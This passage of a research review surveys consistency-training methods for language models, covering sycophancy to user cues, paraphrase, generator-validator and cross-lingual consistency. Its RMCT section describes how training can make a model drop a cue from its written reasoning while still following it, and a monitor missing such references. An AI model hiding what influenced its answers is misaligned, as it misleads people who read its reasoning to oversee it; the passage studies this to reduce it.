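The model also produced fewer persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Chua and colleagues reviewed 971 explanations, without knowing which model had written each one, and rated the coherence of those that reached the cued answer. Coherent arguments for the cued answer made up 27.2% of all explanations from the original model, 21.9% from the control and 15.1% from the BCT model. A person who cannot check the answer is most likely to accept these explanations. When Chua and colleagues applied cues only to training examples with direct answers, without reasoning, the average biased reasoning rate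 on the held-out cues still fell to 29.9%.

General performance changed little. On a standard test of instruction following, the BCT model scored 8.40 and the original 8.35. But the BCT model did worse on tasks where the right response looks like a mistake, such as copying out a sequence that contains small errors. Accuracy on a group of such tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, while the control scored 49.5%. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model learned to ignore any instruction that seemed misleading, not just users' guesses.

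### No improvement on paraphrases

If BCT made the model's beliefs less fragmented, the model should also answer more consistently when a question is reworded. Chua and colleagues tested this with 600 questions. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, using slang, typos, a different tone or irrelevant background, and checked by hand that the right answer stayed the same. They measured inconsistency as the entropy of the ten answers, which is 0 bits when all ten are identical and 1.16 bits for seven As, two Bs and a C.

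The original model averaged 1.01 bits, and both the BCT model and the control averaged 1.10. So training on cues did no better than fine-tuning on clean prompts. A better score was possible, since GPT-4 scored 0.76 on the same test.

This is strong evidence against integration in that model. A wrapped prompt contains the whole clean prompt, so the model can learn to answer both in the same way by disregarding one sentence, without combining any previously separate information. With two paraphrases, there may be no extra sentence to disregard. If the model recalls a fact under only one wording, it has to make that fact available under both, which BCT on cues never rewards. The result does not show whether training on paraphrases would have worked.

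### Keeping the cue visible in the model's reasoning

BCT's target is the model's response to the prompt without the cue, so the target never mentions the cue. Suppose the model writes that the user favours B, explains why B is wrong and answers D. BCT penalizes this response even if the target also answers D, because the words differ. The model might therefore learn to leave the cue out of its explanation while still letting it affect the answer, which would mislead anyone who reads the explanation to find out what influenced the model. ACT also constrains more than the answer, because it trains the model's activations to match those on the clean prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found that ACT reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as BCT did.

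Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, introduced RMCT to avoid this pressure. It compares only how often an outcome occurs, such as the model choosing the cued option. For each question, the model writes many responses to the clean prompt and many to the wrapped prompt. Let *p* be the share of wrapped-prompt responses that give the cued option and *p*_ref the share of clean-prompt responses that do. Let *T* be 1 if a particular wrapped-prompt response gives the cued option and 0 if it does not. The reward for that response is

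reward = −( *p* − *p*_ref ) ( *T* − *p* ).

Suppose the model gives the cued option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. Each wrapped-prompt response that gives the cued option receives −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and each of the others receives 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. Reinforcement learning makes the cued option less common, and the rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. If the cued option became less common with the cue than without it, the signs would reverse and training would push its rate back up. For a given answer, discussing the cue does not change the reward.

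The reference rate can also be the average or the lowest rate across several prompts, so RMCT can work without a clean prompt. Imran and colleagues tested only the version with a clean prompt. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on logic and common-sense questions that came with an argument for a wrong option. They tested the models with that cue and five others on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic benchmark.

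The main measure was the share of questions on which the model chose the cued option only when the cue was present. On the trained cue, BCT reduced this more than RMCT did for both models. On the held-out cues, the two methods did equally well for Llama. For GPT-OSS-20B, only RMCT lowered the average. BCT failed there mainly because it made the model more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

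Imran and colleagues then counted how often responses mentioned the cue when the model had switched to the cued option. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue substantially less, both for the trained cue and on average across the held-out cues. The matching control model, trained only on clean prompts, mentioned the cue about as often as the original model. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any held-out cue, and the held-out average rose for GPT-OSS-20B. However, RMCT did reduce that model's mentions of the trained cue, so it does not fully solve the problem. If the responses that mention a cue are usually also the ones that follow it, penalizing one behaviour reduces the other.

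Chance might explain part of the fall in cue mentions after BCT. The models answered at most a quarter of these questions correctly, so many of their answers were probably guesses. Even if the cue has no effect, a model that picks the cued option at random 20% of the time on each prompt will seem to switch towards it on 16% of questions (0.8 × 0.2). As training removes the cue's real influence, chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches, and there is less reason for the model to mention the cue when it switches by chance. But BCT and RMCT reduced switching on Llama's held-out cues by similar amounts, and only BCT made the model mention those cues less, a difference that chance alone would not explain.

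The measure of mention was also lenient, because it counted any text that would make no sense without the cue. A person or program monitoring the model without knowing the cue might miss many of these references, so the measure probably overstates how visible the cue's influence was, both before and after training.

RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. It worked with 64 questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000. But RMCT sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 in total, four times the 4,096 examples that BCT used. Neither method changed accuracy on clean prompts by more than the margin of error.

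Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, reran RMCT with the original training program and settings and found a smaller effect. At the middle of the three original learning rates, the switch rate on the trained cue fell from 65% to 36%, compared with a fall to about 14% in the original run's logs. They suggest several possible causes, including the short training run and the limited numerical precision at which they merged the training changes into the model's weights. The merging weakened RMCT in their other tests.

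### Correct suggestions and cues in new places

The earlier experiments tested BCT and RMCT only with cues that favoured wrong answers. A model that ignores everything a user suggests does well on such a test, even though some suggestions are right. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the methods on both correct and incorrect cues. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Google's smaller Gemma 2 2B on 1,213 questions that included a user's suggestion, using BCT, RMCT and two methods that match the model's internal states. The models answered with a single letter, without written reasoning.

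All the methods made the trained cue less effective. The table gives results for BCT and RMCT, as the share of questions on which a cue led the model to the cued wrong answer, out of those it answered correctly without the cue:

| Model | Trained cue | Average of five held-out cues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Gemma after BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% |
| Gemma after RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% |
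| Llama, original | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| Llama after BCT | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| Llama after RMCT | 4.2% | 18.8% |

For Llama, the average effect of BCT on held-out cues was zero because large changes cancelled out. The model became less likely to follow a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation (from 75% to 58%) but more likely to follow an argument for a wrong option (from 51% to 74%). Chua and colleagues found stronger transfer with GPT-3.5. The two studies differ in their models, use of written reasoning and placement of cues, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

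The self-training control reduced the trained cue's influence on Gemma about two thirds as much as BCT did, but slightly increased the cue's influence on Llama. A study without this control could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of the consistency objective.

Part of RMCT's good result on Gemma comes from a preference for one letter. After training, the model answered D to 54% of the questions without a cue, which leaves fewer chances to follow a cue that names another option. When Gupta and colleagues gave the original model a similar preference for D, its held-out average also fell, and RMCT's advantage over BCT nearly disappeared. For Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead after the same correction. At five of the seven learning rates they tried for Gemma, RMCT collapsed almost completely, and the model gave the same letter or no readable answer on at least 95% of questions. The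 theory predicts this degenerate solution, since a model that always answers D gives the cued option equally often with and without the cue.

To see whether the models could still benefit from a correct suggestion, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training. They then added a cue for either the right answer or another wrong one, placing it before the answer options:

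| Model and method | Follows a correct cue, before → after | Follows a wrong cue, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Training reduced the influence of correct and wrong cues by about the same amount. The suggestions in the training data were rarely right, so the models learned to give less weight to suggestions in general. But the original models had followed correct cues only slightly more often than wrong ones, so they already had little ability to tell the two apart.

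The results also depended on where the cue appeared in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues always put it before the question in training. With the cue in the same place at test time, BCT removed 95% of its harmful effect on Gemma, but only 40% when the cue came just after the answer options and 18% when it came at the end of the prompt. On Llama, BCT removed 72% of the effect at the trained position and increased the effect at both later positions. Later cues had a stronger effect before training, but among cues of similar original strength on Gemma, BCT still removed 93% of the effect when the cue came before the options and 46% when it came after them. RMCT's results on Llama depended much less on position, and it removed 62% of the effect when the cue came at the end of the prompt.

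A model that ignores a biasing sentence in one place but follows it in another has learned something narrow, closer to output smoothing than to integration. Varying the sentence's position during training, as Chua and colleagues did, helps but can make the training less effective at some positions. On Gemma, it raised the reduction in the sentence's influence at the end of the prompt from 18% to 93%. On Llama, the reduction at the end was 55%, but the reduction at the front fell from 72% to 38%.

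Later training can also weaken the effect. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, every trained model followed the cue more often. With BCT, the rate rose from 12% to 19% for Gemma and from 35% to 49% for Llama. The original models changed by similar amounts, which suggests that the fine-tuning made models more responsive to cues in general rather than specifically undoing the consistency training.

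BCT trains a model to repeat its clean answers even when they are wrong. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, only 45% of Gemma's clean answers in the training set were correct, and 53% of Llama's. The user's suggestion was correct on 239 of the training questions. BCT trained Gemma to reject the correct suggestion and repeat its own wrong answer on 144 of these questions, and trained Llama to do so on 114.

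Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by using the correct answers. They kept the clean answers that were right, corrected the wrong ones when the suggestion was right, and dropped the remaining questions. After this version of BCT, Gemma followed correct cues 24 percentage points less than the original model did, and wrong cues 23 points less. With ordinary BCT, the reductions were 38 and 30 points. The new version had a weaker effect, but it still reduced the following of correct cues about as much as wrong ones. They consider a different method more promising. It uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for the right answer whether or not the cue is correct, and half of the cues are correct. Models trained this way kept their performance when the cue was right, but the method needs labels, which consistency training is meant to do without.

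## Experiments across paraphrases and answer formats

Training on cues did not make GPT-3.5 more consistent across paraphrases, but that training never included paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues had trained on paraphrases directly in 2021. Their ParaRel collection has 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. Each pattern has a blank for the answer, as in "Homeland originally aired on ___" and "Homeland premiered on ___". The model BERT fills the blank from a list of possible answers, and a pair of patterns counts as consistent if BERT chooses the same answer for both.

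BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, had room for improvement. It got 45.8% of the facts right in the standard wording and 63.0% right in at least one wording. Some of that difference is luck, since each kind of fact has between 2 and 20 wordings, which gives the model more than one chance to guess correctly.

The training loss had two parts. For every pair of patterns about the same fact, the consistency part added the KL divergence between the two answer distributions in both directions. The other part was BERT's ordinary fill-in-the-blank training, applied to the same patterns. Elazar and colleagues trained on three kinds of fact, used three more to choose settings, and tested on the remaining 25:

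| Model | Consistency | Accuracy | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Trained with both parts | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary part only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency part only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |

The gain extended to kinds of fact absent from training, so BERT had not just memorized which sentences go together. But the ordinary part alone accounts for almost half of the gain in consistency and most of the small gain in accuracy. In the last row, which leaves out the ordinary part, consistency rose by 22.6 points while accuracy fell below 24.4%, the score a model would get by always naming the most common answer. Elazar and colleagues also fine-tuned the more consistent model on reading comprehension, where it did no better than the original, even on paraphrased questions.

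Training without a consistency objective can have similar effects. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with ten versions that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The original model was 81.9% consistent on ParaRel, and the fine-tuned versions ranged from 80.5% to 84.8%, with little change in accuracy. On most other measures, nearly all the fine-tuned versions were more consistent than the original.

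### Producing an answer and judging it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, by Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), measures how often a model acting as *validator* agrees with the answers it produced as *generator*. A model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent, so they sometimes asked the generator for a wrong answer, which the validator should reject, or had the validator choose between two options in random order. With these designs, random judgments would score 50%. GPT-4's consistency averaged 75.8% over five tasks.

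To close the gap, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own agreeing responses:

1. Ask the model a question and save its answer.
2. Ask the same model to judge that answer.
3. Keep the pair only if the judgment agrees with the answer.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce both the answers and the judgments in the pairs that remain.
5. Use the new model to generate another set of pairs, and train the original model on those.

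No step uses a correct answer from outside the model. Suppose the model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Filtering then keeps the 60 answers that agree with the model's own judgment, of which 45 are correct. This raises the accuracy of the training data from 60% to 75%, but the other 15 pairs train the model both to give a wrong answer and to judge it correct. If the model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and then confirms it, training strengthens both responses. The next round will probably keep the pair, because the answer and the judgment will still agree.

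The filter also becomes less useful as training succeeds. Once the validator accepts all the model's answers, all 100 pairs pass, and the training data is no more accurate than the generator's output. Filtering helps only if the generator and the validator make different errors, which is a weaker requirement than the independence that majority voting needs. On trivia questions, Li and colleagues found that answers on which the generator and validator agreed scored 10% higher than those on which they disagreed.

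They tested the method on Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The table gives results before training and after three rounds:

| Task | Consistency | Validator accuracy | Generator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 62.9 → 96.5 | 74.3 → 82.9 | 66.8 → 72.7 |
| Changing one number to reach a new total | 71.2 → 97.0 | 97.0 → 96.3 | 44.1 → 47.5 |
| Keeping to a persona when the task conflicts with it | 49.0 → 98.0 | 81.7 → 99.6 | 41.8 → 83.7 |
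| Trivia | 79.9 → 96.4 | 65.4 → 69.6 | 66.3 → 67.5 |
| Rewriting text in a given style | 75.9 → 93.9 | 75.4 → 85.3 | 89.2 → 88.4 |
| Replying harmlessly to harmful questions | 51.6 → 82.8 | 85.7 → 96.7 | 75.4 → 83.7 |

On average, consistency rose from 65.1% to 94.1%, validator accuracy from 79.9% to 88.4%, and the generator's score from 63.9 to 73.9. These averages hardly changed for a control model trained on the unfiltered pairs. The improvement therefore came from selecting pairs that agree, rather than from fine-tuning on the model's own responses.

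The persona task is the best evidence for integration here. Before training, Alpaca was much better at recognizing writing that fitted the persona than at producing it. After training it could do both, using the information behind its judgments in its writing as well. Li and colleagues note that when one role is much stronger than the other, the agreeing pairs mostly reflect the stronger role's ability, so only the weaker role improves.

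The results on trivia were the opposite. The generator scored 67.5, slightly below the control's 68.4, while consistency reached 96.4%. If the two scores describe the same questions, the model endorsed its own wrong answer on at least 28.9% of them, or almost nine in ten of its errors. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because exact-match scoring may have rejected some correct answers with unusual wording.

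Consistency and accuracy also moved in opposite directions in later rounds. Between the first and third rounds, average consistency rose from 85.9% to 94.1%, but the generator's average score fell from 76.4 to 73.9. On the task of reaching a new total, its score fell from 63.1 to 47.5. The filter removing fewer errors each time could explain this pattern, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

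Consistency also rose on material that was not in the training data, from 71.4% to 86.1% on a different set of trivia questions, from 65.9% to 87.1% on new writing styles, and from 75.3% to 89.9% on new categories of harmful question. These figures measure only agreement. With the smaller Alpaca-7B, consistency in the style task rose from 60.7% to 82.2% while the generator's score fell from 61.2 to 59.8. Li and colleagues suspect that too many of the smaller model's agreeing pairs were poor.

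### Matching rankings of many answers

Li and colleagues checked only the answers that a model produced. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to less likely answers. Gemma 2 2B answered "Yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as the ending of "A poodle is a kind of". It gave "fruit" the highest probability as the ending of the equivalent sentence about olives, but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

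Their method, RankAlign, takes two question–answer pairs and trains the validator to rank them in the same order as the generator. Let *w* be the pair whose answer the generator finds more likely and *l* the other. With its sensitivity setting at 1, the loss is

−log [ *p*(Yes | *w*) / ( *p*(Yes | *w*) + *p*(Yes | *l*) ) ].

If the validator assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.2 for olives and 0.9 for poodles, but the generator ranks the olive answer higher, the loss is 1.70. Swapping the two validator probabilities would reduce it to 0.20. RankAlign thus accounts for something the earlier measure missed, but it uses the generator's ranking as the target even when that ranking is wrong.

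The main measure was the correlation between generator and validator scores, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. On questions about categories, training raised Gemma's correlation from 0.76 to 0.94 with little change in accuracy. On trivia, it rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the model became much worse in both roles. As validator, it accepted only 39.8% of correct answers, down from 63.7%. As generator, its score for ranking the correct answer highly fell from 52.8 to 9.6 out of 100. The loss has no term that preserves the generator's abilities, and both roles share the same weights. With Llama models, the generator's accuracy on trivia hardly changed, so training does not always cause this damage.

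Transfer was also uneven. Training Gemma on categories raised its correlation on trivia by 0.20, while training it on trivia lowered its correlation on categories by 0.20.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, a follow-up by Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains why the two sets of scores should not simply match. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same event, so a validator should accept both, but a generator can reasonably use the common name far more often. The follow-up corrects for this by comparing an answer's probability when the prompt requests a correct answer with its probability when the prompt requests an incorrect one. If these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.004 for the common name, and 0.001 and 0.00001 for the rare one, the ratio is 100 for both names and their corrected scores are equal.

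On a category test with Gemma 2 9B, this correction raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.48 before any training, so part of the apparent inconsistency came from differences in how common the answers are. The follow-up's training method, FLORA, aligns the corrected generator scores with the validator's ranking. It also trains on some labelled answers, so its gains in accuracy do not come from consistency alone. FLORA's best version was better than a control trained only on the labelled answers at scoring correct answers above incorrect ones in five of six comparisons, and worse in the sixth. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues did not show that the model's top answers improved.

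### Learning consistent answers from a stronger model

In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned smaller Llama models on data written by GPT-4. GPT-4 rewords a question four times, answers each version and shortens the answers. It then chooses the best answer to each version from a list that also contains the known correct answer. Because the method relies on correct answers and a stronger model, it is not consistency training in the strict sense.

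Models fine-tuned with Chain of Guidance were more than twice as consistent as the originals, but the controls show that most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning. On one measure of whether answers to paraphrases imply each other, Llama 3 8B scored 0.216 originally, 0.501 after full fine-tuning without Chain of Guidance, and 0.531 with it.

Llama 2 7B's answers were also checked for accuracy, using versions fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights. Accuracy was 49.9% for the original model, 52.3% for the control and 53.1% with Chain of Guidance. Both answers were correct in 32.6%, 32.5% and 34.7% of paraphrase pairs, respectively. Accuracy rose with consistency, but only by 0.8 points more than in the control, and because the training data included correct answers, even that difference can't be attributed to agreement. Models with all their weights fine-tuned were also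 more consistent on question sets outside their training data, while training only the added weights transferred poorly. Fine-tuning reduced performance on grade-school mathematics.

### Votes and consistency rewards

Other recent methods train a model on its own answers. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) give a model several versions of a prompt and use its majority answer as the training target, or *pseudo-label*. A second part of the loss moves the internal representations of versions that received minority or low-confidence answers toward those of versions that received the majority answer with high confidence. They tested this on 11 datasets, each with 4 to 15 versions of every prompt. Training on only some of the formats improved both agreement and performance on the held-out ones. This is good evidence of transfer across formats, but when most versions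 produce the same wrong answer, the method still trains the model to give that answer to all of them.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model uses its answers to a rephrased problem to supervise its answers to the original, and vice versa. Three methods that rewarded a model using only one version of each problem collapsed during training. Exchanging supervision between versions made training more stable. It also typically outperformed majority voting on the original problems, the rephrased ones or both together. Majority voting on both versions used the same problems and wordings, so the extra wordings alone do not explain the benefit.

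The order of the options is another irrelevant feature of multiple-choice questions. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, present each question with its options in five different orders and sample several answers to each. A response earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not. It also earns +λ if it matches the most common choice across all five orders and −λ if it does not, plus small rewards for length and format. Without those small rewards, a correct answer that disagrees with the majority earns 1 − λ and a wrong answer that agrees earns λ − 1, so the correct answer earns more only if λ is below 1. Zheng and colleagues report that bias from option order fell while overall performance stayed high. But the model was also rewarded for correct answers, so this result does not show what rewarding agreement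 alone would do.

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) trains a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to give stable job and investment recommendations when prompts differ only in details such as the user's gender. The rewards use entropy to measure how informative a response is and how much this varies between prompts. Variability fell, but there were no correct answers against which to measure accuracy. Equal entropy also does not guarantee equal advice, since a list of nursing jobs for a woman and a list of engineering jobs for a man could have the same entropy.

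### Comparison with simply varying the prompts

A simpler approach is to fine-tune on correct answers to prompts worded in many ways, with no consistency term. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compares this with two other methods on four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. PPCL penalizes differences between the answer distributions for different wordings, and CoIN brings the internal representations of equivalent prompts closer together. All three methods were trained on labelled data from 48 datasets and tested on 11 datasets from other kinds of task.

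Varying the wording during training helped on its own. For Llama 3.2 1B, the score with the worst wording rose from 0.210 to 0.363 when each training batch used a single wording and the wording varied between batches. PPCL and CoIN mostly did no better than the best simple schedule, although each came first on one of the larger models by at least one measure. No method closed the gap between the best and worst wordings, which remained at 40–57%.

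PPCL penalizes differences between a model's answer distributions across wordings, and on new examples from the training tasks it reduced those differences more than any other method did for both Llama models. On the held-out tasks this advantage disappeared, and for Llama 3.2 1B, PPCL was the worst of the methods that used several wordings. This is the pattern expected from output smoothing. Sadrieh and Štefánik note that they tested only one consistency method and did not tune its strength separately for every model, so other versions might do better.

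Sadrieh's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), helps to explain why the effect of wording is harder to train away than the effect of a user's suggestion. Sadrieh found that 54% of the variation in performance on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example. BCT uses the clean prompt as its training target, but no single wording is a reliable target for the others, because the best wording for one question is often not the best for the next.

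The thesis also examined how different wordings change the weights during training. For 57% of the weights, at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions, so averaging the changes partly cancelled them. Sadrieh's alternative, which uses no consistency loss, keeps only the changes that agree with the dominant direction for each weight. In models where training updated all the weights, this nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual examples and barely reduced accuracy.

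## Experiments across languages

Translations are often a better target for consistency training than paraphrases, because a model may have learned a fact in one language from training data that rarely states it in any other. Translation also provides many equivalent prompts, except for questions whose correct answers vary by country.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, asked models about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. One question, in Italian, was where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned his law degree. When the model had to use English, it named the University of Buenos Aires. When it could choose the language most likely to contain the information, it picked Spanish and correctly named the National University of La Plata. On questions like this, accuracy was 38.4% when the model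 answered directly, 44.6% when it reasoned in the language of the question, and 53.1% when it first worked out which language the fact probably came from and used that language.

Changing language helps more than extra attempts alone. On a broader set of facts, 13 attempts in the language of the question produced at least one right answer 76.1% of the time, compared with 86.3% for one attempt through each of 13 languages. These gains came from prompting, so the models already had the information. Consistency training would have to make it available whichever language the user writes in.

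### Measuring agreement between languages

Liu and colleagues measure consistency with *RankC*, which compares how a model ranks the possible answers to a question in two languages. For each number *j*, it takes the top *j* answers in each language and finds the share that appear in both lists. RankC is a weighted average of these shares:

RankC = Σ *w*_j × (share of the top *j* answers in common)

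The weights *w*_j shrink by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) at each step, so the first few answers matter most. With four possible answers, the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. In English it ranks Canberra first, followed by Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, and in French it swaps the first two. The top answers differ, but the top two, three and four contain the same cities, so RankC is 36%. Two random rankings of four answers average 38%, so a score of 50% on four-option questions is not far above chance.

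RankC doesn't measure whether answers are right or why two rankings match. If the answers are the letters A to D, a model biased towards A in both languages will score well even if its rankings don't reflect the content of either question.

### Consistency with and without accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested direct consistency optimization (DCO) on nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families. They used three datasets covering 26 languages in total. MMMLU has general-knowledge questions with four options, and XCSQA has common-sense questions with five. In BMLAMA, the model completes sentences such as "Berlin is the capital of" with a word from a list.

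Their main comparison trained each model on 12 languages at once, using MMMLU. The other method that needed no correct answers was *CALM*, for which Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) had sampled three reasoned answers to each question in English, Chinese and French, and used the most common answer as the target. They translated a response that gave this answer into the language of each response that disagreed, then trained the model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes one response more likely relative to another. They chose the target by vote instead of always using the English answer because the other languages sometimes supply knowledge that the English answers lack.

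The table shows the changes in percentage points after training with each method:

| Model | Method | Consistency | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | CALM | +4.2 | 0.0 | +4.1 |
| | DCO | +10.6 | +4.0 | +9.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | CALM | +3.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| | DCO | +6.5 | +0.9 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | CALM | +0.3 | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| | DCO | +2.7 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
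| Aya-Expanse-8B | CALM | +1.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| | DCO | +5.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | CALM | +3.0 | −2.2 | −5.0 |
| | DCO | +9.4 | +7.5 | +7.6 |

Consistency and accuracy do not always improve together. With DCO, both rose in Qwen2.5-14B, but with CALM, Llama3.1-8B became more consistent and less accurate. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on correct answers, its accuracy outside English rose by 6.7 points, but its consistency rose by only 0.6.

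CALM did better in its original tests. On XCSQA, Llama 3 8B became more consistent (from 57.7% to 61.1%) and more accurate in all six languages. Liu and colleagues blame near-random votes for CALM's poorer results in their comparison. Those votes can't have come from Swahili or Yoruba, which they left out, so the cause remains uncertain.

Wrong majority answers are not always harmful. Wang and colleagues also trained models only on examples where the majority was right, and this did no better overall than training on all the examples. They suggest that a wrong majority answer can still come with better reasoning. For example, one question asks what a farmer who can raise chickens is not yet ready to "move up" to. The majority response wrongly chose a rooster instead of a cow, but it recognized that the phrase means a harder task, which the rejected response did not. Alternatively, the filter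 may have removed enough training data to offset the benefit of cleaner targets.

### Where DCO's gains come from

Some of DCO's largest gains outside English may come from fixing how a model handles multiple-choice questions in a particular language, rather than from transferring knowledge between languages. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 56.8% on MMMLU in Spanish, below the 7B version's 63.4%, even though the larger model was better in English. Its Spanish score probably understated its knowledge. When Liu and colleagues trained each model on only English and Spanish, the larger one gained 12.9 points in Spanish and the smaller one gained 0.7.

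This explanation is less likely for BMLAMA, because its answers are words. When trained on English and one other language at a time, the largest model of each family gained 12 to 18 points on average outside English and 1 to 8 points in English. DCO also worked without English. Training Qwen2.5-14B on Korean and French raised its accuracy from 40.6% to 52.5% in Korean and from 36.7% to 53.7% in French. Each language may have supplied facts that the model lacked in the other. However, none of the comparison methods trained a model on the same prompts in only one language, so practice with the format could explain part of the gain.

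DCO's effect also extends to new subjects. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, then tested it on other subjects in the same languages. Consistency rose by 10 to 11 points in anatomy, medical genetics and two levels of mathematics, and accuracy outside English rose by 4 to 12 points. In world history, consistency rose by about 3 points on average, and accuracy barely changed. Microeconomics questions can't have taught the model anatomy, so the training must have changed something more general about how it answers in those languages, perhaps by improving its access to what it knows in English or its handling of the answer options.

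### When one language is much weaker

Liu and colleagues varied DCO's two strength parameters for Swahili and Yoruba, keeping their product at 1. A higher β₁ gives the second language more influence over the English answers, and a higher β₂ does the reverse:

| Second language | β₁, β₂ | Consistency | Change in English accuracy | Change in second language's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1, 1 | 49.4% → 59.2% | −4.8 | +2.3 |
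| Swahili | 10, 0.1 | 49.4% → 59.5% | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| Swahili | 0.1, 10 | 49.4% → 56.6% | slight rise | +4.2 |
| Yoruba | 1, 1 | 45.7% → 57.2% | −15.9 | −1.2 |
| Yoruba | 10, 0.1 | 45.7% → 55.4% | −20.0 | −1.2 |
| Yoruba | 0.1, 10 | 45.7% → 51.7% | +3.0 | +1.4 |

For both languages, the setting that favoured English gave the smallest rise in consistency and the best accuracy. With equal strengths, the model's answers in English and Yoruba agreed much more often, but were correct less often in both. Choosing the settings by consistency alone would therefore have missed the most accurate one for each language.

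Even the best setting changed 54.2% of the Swahili answers for a net gain of only 4.2 points. Most of the changes must therefore have either replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out, with corrections offset by new errors. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of changed answers and lowering β₁ if too many answers change in the language meant to stay stable. This check needs no labels, but someone still has to decide which language should stay stable.

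### Agreement on mathematics problems

*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to problems with numerical answers. The model translates 1,000 English word problems into the other languages, then writes 32 solutions per language. Each solution's reward is the logarithm of the share of solutions in a target group that reach the same final answer. The target group can be the solutions in the same language, in English, or in all languages combined.

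Suppose 80% of the English solutions and 30% of the Bengali ones give the right answer, 42, and all the others give 40. A Bengali solution then earns the following reward, with "combined" covering just these two languages:

| Target | Reward for 42 | Reward for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Same language (Bengali) | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| English | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| All languages combined | −0.60 | −0.80 |

The same-language target reinforces the wrong answer, while the other two favour the right one. The same-language target also serves as a useful control, since it keeps the problems, the translations and the reinforcement learning but never compares one language with another. The next table gives average accuracy on MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems:

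| Model | Before | Same language | English | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.1% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2% | 48.8% | 61.0% | 59.6% |

The smaller model did slightly better with the combined target, and the larger one with English. Most of the smaller model's improvement came without any comparison between languages, but comparing languages added at least 10 points for the larger model. Elhady and colleagues favour the combined target because it does not depend on one language being dominant. With that target, a 14-billion-parameter version improved from 55.2% to 76.9%.

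Agreement between languages, measured directly in the 7-billion-parameter model, rose substantially. Accuracy still fell in some languages, including Swahili in that model (from 19.8% to 17.6%) and English in the smallest model (from 52.4% to 50.3%).

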